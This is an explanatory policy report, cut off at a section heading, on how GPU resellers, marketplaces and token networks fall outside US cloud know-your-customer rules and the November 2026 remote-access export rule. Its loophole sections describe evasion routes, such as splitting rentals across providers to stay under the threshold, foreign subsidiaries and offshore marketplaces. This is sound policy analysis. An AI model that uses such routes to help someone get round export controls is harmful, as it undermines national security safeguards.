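# GPU rental marketplaces, small resellers and token-based compute networks as gaps in cloud know-your-customer rules

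## Why governments want cloud companies to know their customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing legally require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and check that the information is correct. The idea comes from banking. The US government has taken it up because hackers rent servers under false names, and because companies barred from buying the most powerful AI chips can often rent them instead. It wrote its proposals mostly with large cloud companies in mind. But anyone with a few suitable chips can now rent them out through an online marketplace, and some networks pay chip owners in their own cryptocurrency. It is not yet known how large a gap these smaller sellers leave in the rules, or whether cheap chips would widen it.

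### Renting a GPU by the hour

A GPU is the type of processor on which developers train and run most AI models. This section mainly concerns Nvidia's data-centre chips, such as the H100 and the newer B200. Most AI developers find it impractical to build and run their own data centre, so they rent GPUs. The chip stays in somebody else's building, the customer connects to it over the internet, and the owner charges by the GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour). In mid-October 2026 an index of actual deals put the H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, eight H100s cost about $526 for a day, and a thousand cost just under $2 million for thirty days.

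The legal name for this kind of service is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A US executive order of January 2021 defines it as a service that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". The definition includes free trials and covers both whole machines and shares of one. The provider manages the hardware, while the customer controls the operating system and applications. Someone renting a bare GPU can load any model and train it on any data, whereas a company that runs a chatbot chooses the model and can refuse requests.

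Cloud providers usually do not look at what their customers are doing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that privacy is part of what these companies sell, and that some offer "confidential" computing, which makes it impossible for them to see a customer's data. But providers know from their billing records which type of chip a customer rented, how many and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours and the speed of each chip gives an upper limit on how many operations the customer can have performed. A provider can therefore tell that a customer has rented enough computing power to train a large model, but not whether they trained one.

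Renting advanced chips helps people who can't afford to buy them, as well as people who can afford them but aren't allowed to buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, requires a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement dates from November 2023 and applies even when the office receiving the chips is elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

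When a customer rents chips abroad, the chips go to a data-centre operator in a country such as Indonesia, and only data and results cross the border to the customer. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, worked remotely on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. When Tan wrote, in May 2026, US law allowed all of this, and would have allowed it even if the data centres had been in the United States. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 has narrowed the overseas route by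 introducing a licence requirement for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to such companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

How well renting chips substitutes for buying them depends on what the customer wants to do. Rented chips are of little use for a weapon that has to compute on the battlefield. INF Tech's 2,300 were enough to adjust an existing frontier model but, in Tan's estimate, orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tencent's 15,000 are harder to dismiss. A government might also prefer rentals to sales in one respect, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip after export. For that reason, Egan and Heim argued for closer supervision of Chinese cloud customers instead of a blanket ban. This control depends on the provider knowing which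 customer to cut off.

### The bank model

US banks must run a know-your-customer (KYC) check on new customers. Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. It must then verify these details within a reasonable time and form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It can use documents, such as a passport or driving licence for an individual or articles of incorporation for a company, or compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database. Its written procedures, called a customer identification program, must cover when to refuse an account, close it or report suspicious activity if the bank cannot form that belief. The bank must also check the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists, and keep the identifying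 details for five years after the account closes. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, contains the full text.

A bank may rely on another financial institution's check of a customer only if the reliance is reasonable and the other institution has anti-money-laundering duties, has a federal regulator, and certifies every year, under contract, that it is meeting those duties. This means a regulated institution still does the check when the bank doesn't do it itself. A cloud company that sells to a reseller has no comparable assurance about the reseller's customers unless a rule or contract provides one.

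Banking also shows that such duties can take years to have much effect. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money across days and accounts to stay under the threshold, a practice called structuring. The computing equivalent would be to break a large training project into pieces and rent GPUs for each piece from a different company. Compliance is also expensive. By one estimate that Egan and Heim cite, US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

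### Tracing hackers and noticing AI projects

The older aim of cloud KYC, unrelated to AI, is to make foreign hackers easier to trace. The 2021 order responded to hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before investigators could complete a legal demand for it. It singled out foreign resellers of US services for making it easier for these hackers to get access and "evade detection". Providers would verify foreign customers and keep records of their names, national identification numbers, means of payment (including cryptocurrency wallet addresses), email addresses, telephone numbers, and the times and internet addresses of their logins.

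The newer aim is to notice AI development that a government has restricted or thinks dangerous. A government might restrict projects by a company with links to the Chinese military, whatever model it is building, and might also worry that a respectable American laboratory's next model could help a non-expert design a biological weapon. Egan and Heim wanted a KYC scheme to serve both purposes, with providers reporting high-risk customers to the government and the government learning early who was training the largest models.

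US policy has since picked up parts of this. BIS's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined identity checks on foreign cloud customers with a duty to report certain large AI training runs by them. In January 2026, BIS made "rigorous" KYC procedures by the recipient, aimed at unauthorised remote users, one of its conditions for certain chip export licences. BIS (2026) said the purpose of its November 2026 rule was to stop remote computing in third countries from circumventing existing chip controls.

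The two aims call for rather different rules. A hacker may need only one cheap server for a few days, so a rule meant to trace hackers has to cover very small accounts, and its records are useful mostly after an attack. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs for a long time, and the government wants to know about it before the training ends, so a rule for that purpose can exempt nearly all customers. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. They proposed light checks on all IaaS customers and thorough checks on those above the threshold. They conceded that some dangerous models, including ones relevant to chemical and biological weapons, need far less computing power and would fall below it.

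Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light, for reasons that depended on the state of the market. GPUs were scarce in 2023. A customer who wanted thousands of them had to ask well in advance and negotiate with a sales team, and the cloud company would probably look into that customer anyway to be sure of getting paid. The providers affected would also be few and rich, and Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. If GPUs were plentiful and many companies rented them out, neither assumption would be safe.

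### The chain of sellers

There are already many more sellers than those five. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* tracks prices from more than 35 providers, and they are not all the same kind of business.

- Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and much else.
- Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs.
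- A reseller rents or buys capacity from one provider and rents it on to customers of its own.
- A GPU marketplace, such as Vast.ai, is a company-run platform that matches renters with many hosts (the people or companies whose GPUs are for rent) and handles the payment.
- A token network is a marketplace that runs partly on blockchain software and pays its hosts at least partly in its own cryptocurrency.

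The same GPU can pass through more than one of these sellers. A neocloud might rent a block of machines to a reseller, which lists the spare ones on a marketplace, where a stranger rents them for a weekend. Each seller could honestly claim to know its own customer, but the neocloud would not know who is using its chips. Renters may hardly notice the differences between sellers. GPUTable, for example, shows Amazon's and Microsoft's prices on the same page as Vast.ai's.

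### What a glut might change

A glut is a period when providers offer far more GPU capacity than renters want at prices that recover its cost. People who worry about how a glut would affect know-your-customer rules are making two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One possibility is that capacity would move to sellers outside the rules. Owners of idle GPUs would want to earn something from them, so they would offer them through resellers, marketplaces and token networks, where customers who wanted to avoid questions would then find more to rent. This would matter only if the chips that moved were powerful enough, and available in large enough groups, to be useful to the people the rules are meant to catch. The smaller sellers would also have to survive the low prices.

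The other claim concerns sellers that the rules do cover. Checking customers costs money and turns some of them away. A company with a waiting list can bear both, but one with half its machines idle might accept a blurred passport scan or decide not to ask who is behind a newly formed company. Checks can therefore get worse even when the rule and the firms subject to it stay the same.

GPUs are scarce in late 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that its cloud business has sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) puts rents for the B200 about 9% below their recent peak but still 48% above their level in late August. A glut is therefore only a possibility, though investors had begun to worry about one by the end of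 November.

### Three ways to be outside the rules

"Outside the rules" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide between them.

Sometimes a rule as written does not cover the seller. The 2021 order applies to providers that are "United States persons", which means American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country. A foreign company renting out its own GPUs from its own building abroad is none of these, so it can legally ignore the order's identity checks. Only a change to the order's text or a law in the company's own country would require it to carry them out.

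In other cases the rules cover the seller but nobody can enforce them. The order's definition of a provider has no minimum size, and a "person" can be an individual, so on a plain reading an American who rents out two GPUs from a spare room is a provider, just as Amazon is. Such a person seems unlikely ever to be inspected. Tan notes that BIS is already stretched thin by checking exports of physical chips, and that renters can hide behind shell companies, mask their location and spread their work over several data centres. Enforcement can take years even against a large, visible seller. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms. Megaspeed was still under criminal investigation in November 2026 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China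 from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A better-drafted definition would not help with any of this, but more staff might, and so might better technical means of seeing where chips are and who is using them.

The identity checks that BIS proposed in January 2024 have not become final. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on a site that tracks US rulemaking, shows neither an effective date nor a matching final rule. The proposal therefore does not require either Amazon or the owner of the two GPUs in the spare room to identify foreign customers, and a customer who moved from one to the other would not avoid any check under it.

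## What the proposed US customer identification rule would require

BIS published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. The rule is still not binding as of December 2026, but it is the US government's fullest statement of what a cloud company should know about its customers. Its definitions also show how far down the chain of sellers the government meant to reach. The rule would cover small companies and purchases of any size.

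### Identifying foreign customers

Every provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. It would first have to determine which customers are foreign, because it would have to verify only those customers' identities. A customer is foreign if it is not a "United States person", a term taken from the 2021 executive order. The term includes anyone located in the United States, such as a Chinese student living in Boston. A Canadian company renting from Toronto would be foreign.

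If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to check its beneficial owners, whom BIS defined as individuals who either have "substantial control" over the customer or own at least 25% of it. No further checks would be needed if the customer and all its beneficial owners are United States persons. But if a company registered in Delaware has a shareholder in Shenzhen with a 30% stake, the provider would have to identify that shareholder and verify the details, even though the company is American. Five shareholders in Shenzhen with 20% each would all be below the 25% threshold, so the provider would have to check only those with substantial control. BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

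The provider would collect each foreign customer's or foreign beneficial owner's name, payment details, contact details and login records, as the 2021 order called for. It would also ask for an address, where the customer will use the service and, for a company, the jurisdiction whose law it is organised under and the names of its beneficial owners. BIS dropped the order's national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. The list still goes well beyond what companies were used to asking for. Commenters told BIS in a 2021 consultation that providers had no standard set of questions but normally wanted an email address and a payment method.

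The provider would have to verify the customer's identity before opening an account, using documents, other methods it chooses, or both. The standard is "reasonable belief", the same one US banks use. Each provider could decide which documents to accept and how thoroughly to check, depending on its size, its products and the risks it sees. It would also have to write down when it would refuse an account, when it would close one, and what a customer could do while a check was under way. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify first, and BIS asked commenters whether providers should be able to give customers access before finishing the check. This matters for GPU rental because someone who rents eight H100s for a weekend could finish using them before the check is complete.

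For two years after a customer closed or last used an account, providers would have to keep the customer's identifying details, a copy or description of any documents, and a note of how they resolved discrepancies. Banks must keep such records for three years longer. BIS assumed in its cost analysis that cloud providers would check customers against lists of known malicious hackers, much as banks check for terrorists, but the text of the proposed rule does not require this.

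The duty to identify customers would not require a provider to refuse them. A US neocloud that rented a thousand H100s to a Chinese company would fully meet that duty if it verified the company and its owners and filed copies of their passports. Export controls and sanctions would determine whether the rental was legal.

### What providers would tell the government

A provider would send the Commerce Department a certification form, renewed every year, describing how it verifies customers and how it detects hacking and large AI training runs. The form would also include the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and details of every foreign account the provider had failed to verify, including the date it would shut the account down. The provider would keep the names of most customers in its own records and not report them. A new provider would have to file the form before serving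 its first foreign customer.

Commerce could ask for the program itself and expect it within ten days. It could also point out shortcomings, conduct its own assessment or request an audit. BIS planned to choose whom to assess based on risk, which it would judge from the filings and public information.

A provider could apply for an exemption from most of these requirements. It would need an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", which would focus on watching what customers do instead of establishing who they are. The provider would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, odd account activity or complaints from victims, and respond to them by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, closing the account or calling the police. Before granting an exemption, the Commerce Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and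 consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and had joined an industry consortium for sharing data on abuse. Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time.

The exemption makes sense as a way to deal with hacking, because victims complain. It works less well for AI development, because a company training a model on rented GPUs attacks nobody and may never set off any of these warnings. BIS would still require exempt providers to report large training runs under a separate duty.

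### Resellers abroad

BIS has little direct power over a company in Singapore that rents American servers and then rents them to others, so the proposal would make the American supplier responsible for the reseller's checks. A US provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same standard. The provider would have to collect a copy of the reseller's program, file a yearly certification for it, and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not doing the checks, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had still not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

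It is unclear how far down a chain of resellers the requirement would extend. BIS described a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. If a Singapore reseller with such an account sold to a second reseller in Malaysia, it would have to verify the Malaysian company. But the Malaysian company would have no account with the US provider, so under that description nobody would have to make it check its own customers. BIS did not know how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat that information as confidential. It guessed that about half of US providers had at least one.

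The proposal also includes what the 2021 order calls special measures, which go further than identity checks. The Commerce Secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using US cloud services for hacking or supplying them to hackers, or for a whole country where many people do this. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have 180 days to comply, but a hacker may need a server for only a few days, so the measures seem better suited to cutting off a reseller that keeps supplying hackers than to catching the hackers themselves.

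### Reporting large AI training runs

The rule's AI-specific duty would require a US provider to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning of a deal with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The report would include the customer's name, the estimated number of operations in the training run, the run's expected start and end dates, the main type of AI chip and a description of how the customer protects the finished model from theft. Foreign resellers would send the same report to their US supplier, which would forward it to Commerce.

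BIS described the models the rule would cover by their capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, automating attacks or producing disinformation. It left the technical conditions, possibly including a threshold of computing power, to later interpretive rules. The proposal therefore sets no computing threshold, and a provider could not tell from it which training runs to report.

The proposed rule borrows its broad definition of "knowledge" from export law. It includes being aware that something is very probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A neocloud that rented several thousand GPUs to a foreign AI laboratory for three months would find it hard to claim ignorance. The deal need not involve cash. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up partly with credits for its own cloud and has reason to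 believe that the start-up will use them to train such a model.

The reporting requirement is much easier to avoid than the identity check. A foreign customer that split a training run across ten US providers would have to identify itself to each one, because the identity check has no threshold. But each provider might see only an ordinary rental and have nothing to report. Each would keep its own records, and nobody would be responsible for combining them.

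### Who counts as a provider

Whether a seller has any of these duties depends on a few definitions. The proposal keeps the 2021 order's wording for an "IaaS product", which refers to "fundamental computing resources" on which customers run their own software. BIS read this broadly enough to include services that only relay internet traffic, so GPU rental clearly qualifies.

A "U.S. IaaS provider" is "any United States person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product". A "reseller" is someone with a "Reseller Account", which is an account for obtaining IaaS products to offer "in whole or in part, to a third party". BIS treated American resellers of US cloud services as providers.

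The duties fall only on US providers of *U.S. IaaS products*, which must be owned by an American or operated inside the United States. This extra condition makes no difference to a company renting out its own machines in Texas, but it may determine whether the duties apply to a platform that rents out other people's machines.

### Five sellers

In the simplest case, a US neocloud with its own data centres would owe every duty described above. It could, however, put some of its business outside the rule by setting up a subsidiary abroad. Commenters told BIS in 2021 that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the executive order, and BIS agreed to exclude them, but not foreign branches. The checks would therefore apply to a data centre the neocloud built in Norway as a branch, but not to one owned by a Norwegian subsidiary that dealt with the customers itself. A subsidiary that resold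 its American parent's machines would be a foreign reseller, so the parent would have to make it run the checks.

The rule would also cover small US resellers. BIS considered exempting small companies but decided against it because it thought even one unregulated small seller could let attackers in. A reseller's customer identification program would only have to suit the size of its business. The reseller could adopt its supplier's program by agreement instead of writing its own, but it would still have to establish who its own customers were.

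Such a reseller might escape the rule because nobody would notice it. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, a range that shows how little it knew about this part of the market. The upper figure adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers to a core group of 25 cloud companies, though BIS expected that most of those resellers did not sell cloud services. Neither figure includes individuals who rent out their own GPUs. The system also relies on sellers to come forward and file a certification. Those who fail to do so could be fined up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. For a day's rental of eight H100s, worth about $526, the maximum fine would be nearly 500 times the sale. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. These penalties may do little to deter a seller who expects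 never to hear from BIS.

The proposed definitions do not clearly cover a US-run marketplace whose hosts are abroad. Suppose a company in San Francisco lists a GPU that belongs to someone in Poland, and a customer in Vietnam rents it. The company is a United States person. It advertises the machine and takes the money, so it seems to "offer" the service. But BIS did not define "offers", and the company could reply that the Polish host is the seller and that it only introduces the host to the customer. The company could also argue that a GPU in Poland with a Polish owner is not a US product. However, the product might be the rental service, which the company does own, and BIS wrote that it regards reseller accounts as IaaS products. The broader reading, which would cover the marketplace, is probably better, given how widely BIS drew its other definitions. But a marketplace that did not want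 to check its customers would have a respectable argument for not doing so, and a final rule would need to settle the point.

The Polish host would have no obligations under either reading. An American host might, and the allowance for small businesses would not help it. That allowance lets a reseller adopt the customer identification program of the provider whose service it resells. On a marketplace, the small business is the host, which supplies the GPU itself, and BIS made no provision for hosts to rely on the marketplace's checks.

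A foreign marketplace that uses no US cloud and lists no American hosts is outside the proposal because it is not a United States person and does not sell a US product. The special measures do not apply to it either, since they are orders to US providers. Several commenters told BIS in 2021 that the threat of special measures would push foreign customers towards companies based abroad. A foreign company that owned 50,000 GPUs would be outside the rule, as would one that owned five.

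The obligations change if an American lists a machine on that marketplace, because the American is then arguably a US provider and the marketplace a foreign reseller. On that reading, someone renting out two GPUs at home would have to obtain the marketplace's identification program, certify it to Commerce every year and cut the marketplace off if it failed to check its customers. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this. The text was written for large suppliers with resellers beneath them, and it gives odd results when the supplier is the smallest party in the deal.

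The last case is a token network with no clear operator. BIS defined an "entity" to include groups and associations, so a network might count as a "person" without having a company behind it. But to be a United States person, the group would have to be organised under American law or located in the country, and it is hard to show that a loose collection of hosts in many countries meets either condition. If a company or foundation runs the network in practice, it might be the provider. Otherwise, the only possible providers under the rule are the individual American hosts. BIS defines an account as a "formal business relationship" and a customer as someone who "contracts with" the provider. A host who receives a computing job and a payment from an unknown wallet may have neither a relationship nor a contract of that kind. If the rule did apply, the host would have to collect names, addresses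 and ownership details from people the software never puts them in touch with. BIS's list of information to collect includes a wallet address, but only as a record of how the customer paid.

### What the revoked order took with it

The proposed rule would carry out Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, and part of Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, according to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The 2021 order is the basis for the identity checks, record-keeping and special measures. The 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, added the report on AI training. Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

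The loss of the 2023 order affects the reseller duty as well as the AI report. In that order, the president told Commerce to make US providers ensure that their foreign resellers verify customers, and BIS cited that instruction when it proposed the duty. The reseller duty could arguably still rest on the 2021 order, which identifies foreign resellers as a problem and mentions the identity of any foreign "sub-lessee". The AI report is harder to base on the 2021 order, which concerns hacking but contains no instruction to report what customers are training.

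The core identity check still has its original legal basis, so BIS could in principle finalise that part. The 2021 order does not obviously require BIS to do so, because it directed the Commerce Secretary only to propose regulations for comment. BIS did that three years later, after a preliminary consultation that drew 21 responses. If BIS finalised the check, providers would probably have about a year to comply.

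### Two bills with the same sponsor

A statute would make the identity check harder to undo, since a president cannot revoke one. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had a short bill drafted for this purpose. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would order Commerce to make US providers verify their foreign customers and to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment. If a customer had links to a "specified foreign entity", a category defined in the tax code, the provider would also have to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. This goes further than the 2024 proposal, which would leave most such records with the provider.

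But it does not require providers to make foreign resellers check customers or to file a separate report on training runs, even though its title mentions AI training. It covers "United States providers of United States IaaS products" without explaining either term, so Commerce would still have to answer the questions about marketplaces and token networks.

Gottheimer does not appear to have introduced that text. On 26 June 2026 he and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, announced a Cloud Security Act. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, describes the bill as letting cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. Federal law generally stops them from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, and the bill would make an exception. The U.S. House of Representatives'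 official record, *Cloud Security Act* (2026), shows that H.R. 9546 was introduced on 30 June and sent to the Judiciary Committee. The bill's full title, which concerns "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government", fits this account.

The announcement caused some confusion. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud companies to verify their users. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* described an untitled, unnumbered bill in almost the same words as the January draft. Most likely, the older text went out with the announcement and the sponsors then introduced a different one. Under a voluntary reporting law, a company could choose not to identify its customers without penalty.

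The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, is separate from both texts. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS license and penalise remote access to controlled chips as it already does exports. It is an export-control measure, and any duty to identify cloud customers would depend on how BIS used this power.

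## The November 2026 export rule and its size threshold

Until November 2026, US export law controlled the shipment of advanced chips abroad but mostly did not cover their remote use once they were there. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November covers remote use when companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries rent large amounts of computing power. The rule is binding, unlike the 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers. But it applies only above a threshold equal to about 760 H100s, while a host on a GPU marketplace may own only eight.

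### Renting was not exporting

Export law traditionally deals with things that cross a border, such as a machine or a copy of a program, and a rented GPU does not. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley Rein. BIS also took the view that an American company could let foreigners use a program on its server without "exporting" it, as long as they could not download the code and received no licence key or controlled technology.

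This left an obvious way around the chip controls, and Chinese companies were already using it before the H100 became the standard. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, accessed Nvidia's older A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. By 2026 the business was much larger. Parekh, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes giant data centres in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

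BIS had made some exceptions before November. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts that in May 2025 BIS warned that exporting training chips might require a licence if the exporter knew that a model trained on them could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country. That test depends on a model's possible uses, which a company renting out bare GPUs seldom knows. BIS's January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China required exporters to list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. This requirement was a condition for licensing particular shipments and did not apply to cloud companies in general.

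The legal status of older rentals is now in dispute. In the text of the new rule, BIS makes claims about past data-centre deals with Chinese customers that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may have broken the law. BIS has so far been lenient about chips already in place. Guidance from May 2026 allowed data centres that might have received chips without the necessary licence to keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

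### The new licence requirement

The main provision, section 744.24 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, still works by controlling the chip. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data centre can be in any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the published text of the rule, covers "direct or indirect" access, so putting a reseller between the data centre and the Chinese customer would not avoid the requirement.

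An American server maker shipping 1,000 H100s to an operator in Norway would need a licence if the operator had already signed a Chinese AI company as its main tenant, but not under this provision if the operator had no such customers and no plans to find any. Cases in between are harder. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal, so if the operator's last three data centres all served Chinese companies, the maker could not safely avoid asking who the fourth would serve. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

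The operator also needs a licence if it signs the Chinese tenant a year after the chips arrive. The chips have not moved, but export law treats a change in what a chip is used for within a country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chip, including someone who took no part in the original export. A company that bought used H100s from a bankrupt neocloud would therefore be bound. A US chip also remains subject to the rule when it is built into a foreign-made server. For many other products, export law exempts foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but BIS did not allow that exemption here.

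Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Operators that miss it "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but it would matter less to one that already had more GPUs than it could rent out, as many operators would in a glut.

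BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban all large rentals to Chinese companies. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user, because BIS says they do not pose the same security threat. This exemption may be hard to police, because a company can use the same GPUs to recommend videos by day and train a language model at night. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does both kinds of work. An operator that does not look at what its customers run would have to rely on what they tell it.

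A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This requirement depends on where the chips are going, not on how much computing power the buyer will rent to Chinese companies, so it can affect a small host in Kuala Lumpur buying eight H100s, even if it would never come near the 12 million threshold. But the requirement controls the purchase and does not make the host identify anyone who later rents the chips.

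Much of this could still change. BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule, which let the agency skip the usual public comments beforehand. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do so. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up chips. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

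### How many chips it takes

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the rules use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP.

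Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The B200 manages about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. Dividing the threshold by these figures gives:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

A typical AI server holds eight GPUs, so the threshold equals about 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. The table compares the threshold with one such server and with the two large Chinese rentals described earlier, treating INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s.

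| Chips | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 H100s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| 8 B200s | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| 757 H100s | 11,984,824 | 99.9% |
| INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia | 82,800,000 | 6.9 times |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540,000,000 | 45 times |

The threshold is low enough to cover the deals that worried the US government, but far above anything a single small host could offer. Even a company with 700 H100s could rent all of them to a Chinese AI laboratory without reaching it.

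The threshold applies to the computing power that goes to the restricted companies, not the size of the data centre. An operator with 10,000 H100s could apparently rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without a licence. It is less clear whether it could instead rent 400 each to two unrelated Chinese companies. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for access by "companies", which suggests adding them together. On the second reading, the operator would be over the limit, and it would need to track the total computing power it rents to all its Chinese customers.

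TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a rental lasts. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a year gets six times as much computing as one that rents 1,500 for a month, but only the shorter rental exceeds the threshold. Customers can therefore do serious work while staying below it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 757 H100s, that would take about five months and cost roughly $7.6 million at October's rental price. V3 is now an old model, and a frontier laboratory would not want to wait that long for each training run, but 757 chips are more than enough to adapt an existing model or train a smaller specialised one.

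A customer could also rent 750 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. The threshold applies to a data centre or a linked group of data centres, and nobody adds up what one customer rents around the world. Training one model across distant sites would be slower, because it means moving a lot of data between them. Running a finished model this way would be much easier, because each site could answer its own share of the requests.

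### Could thousands of hosts count as one data centre?

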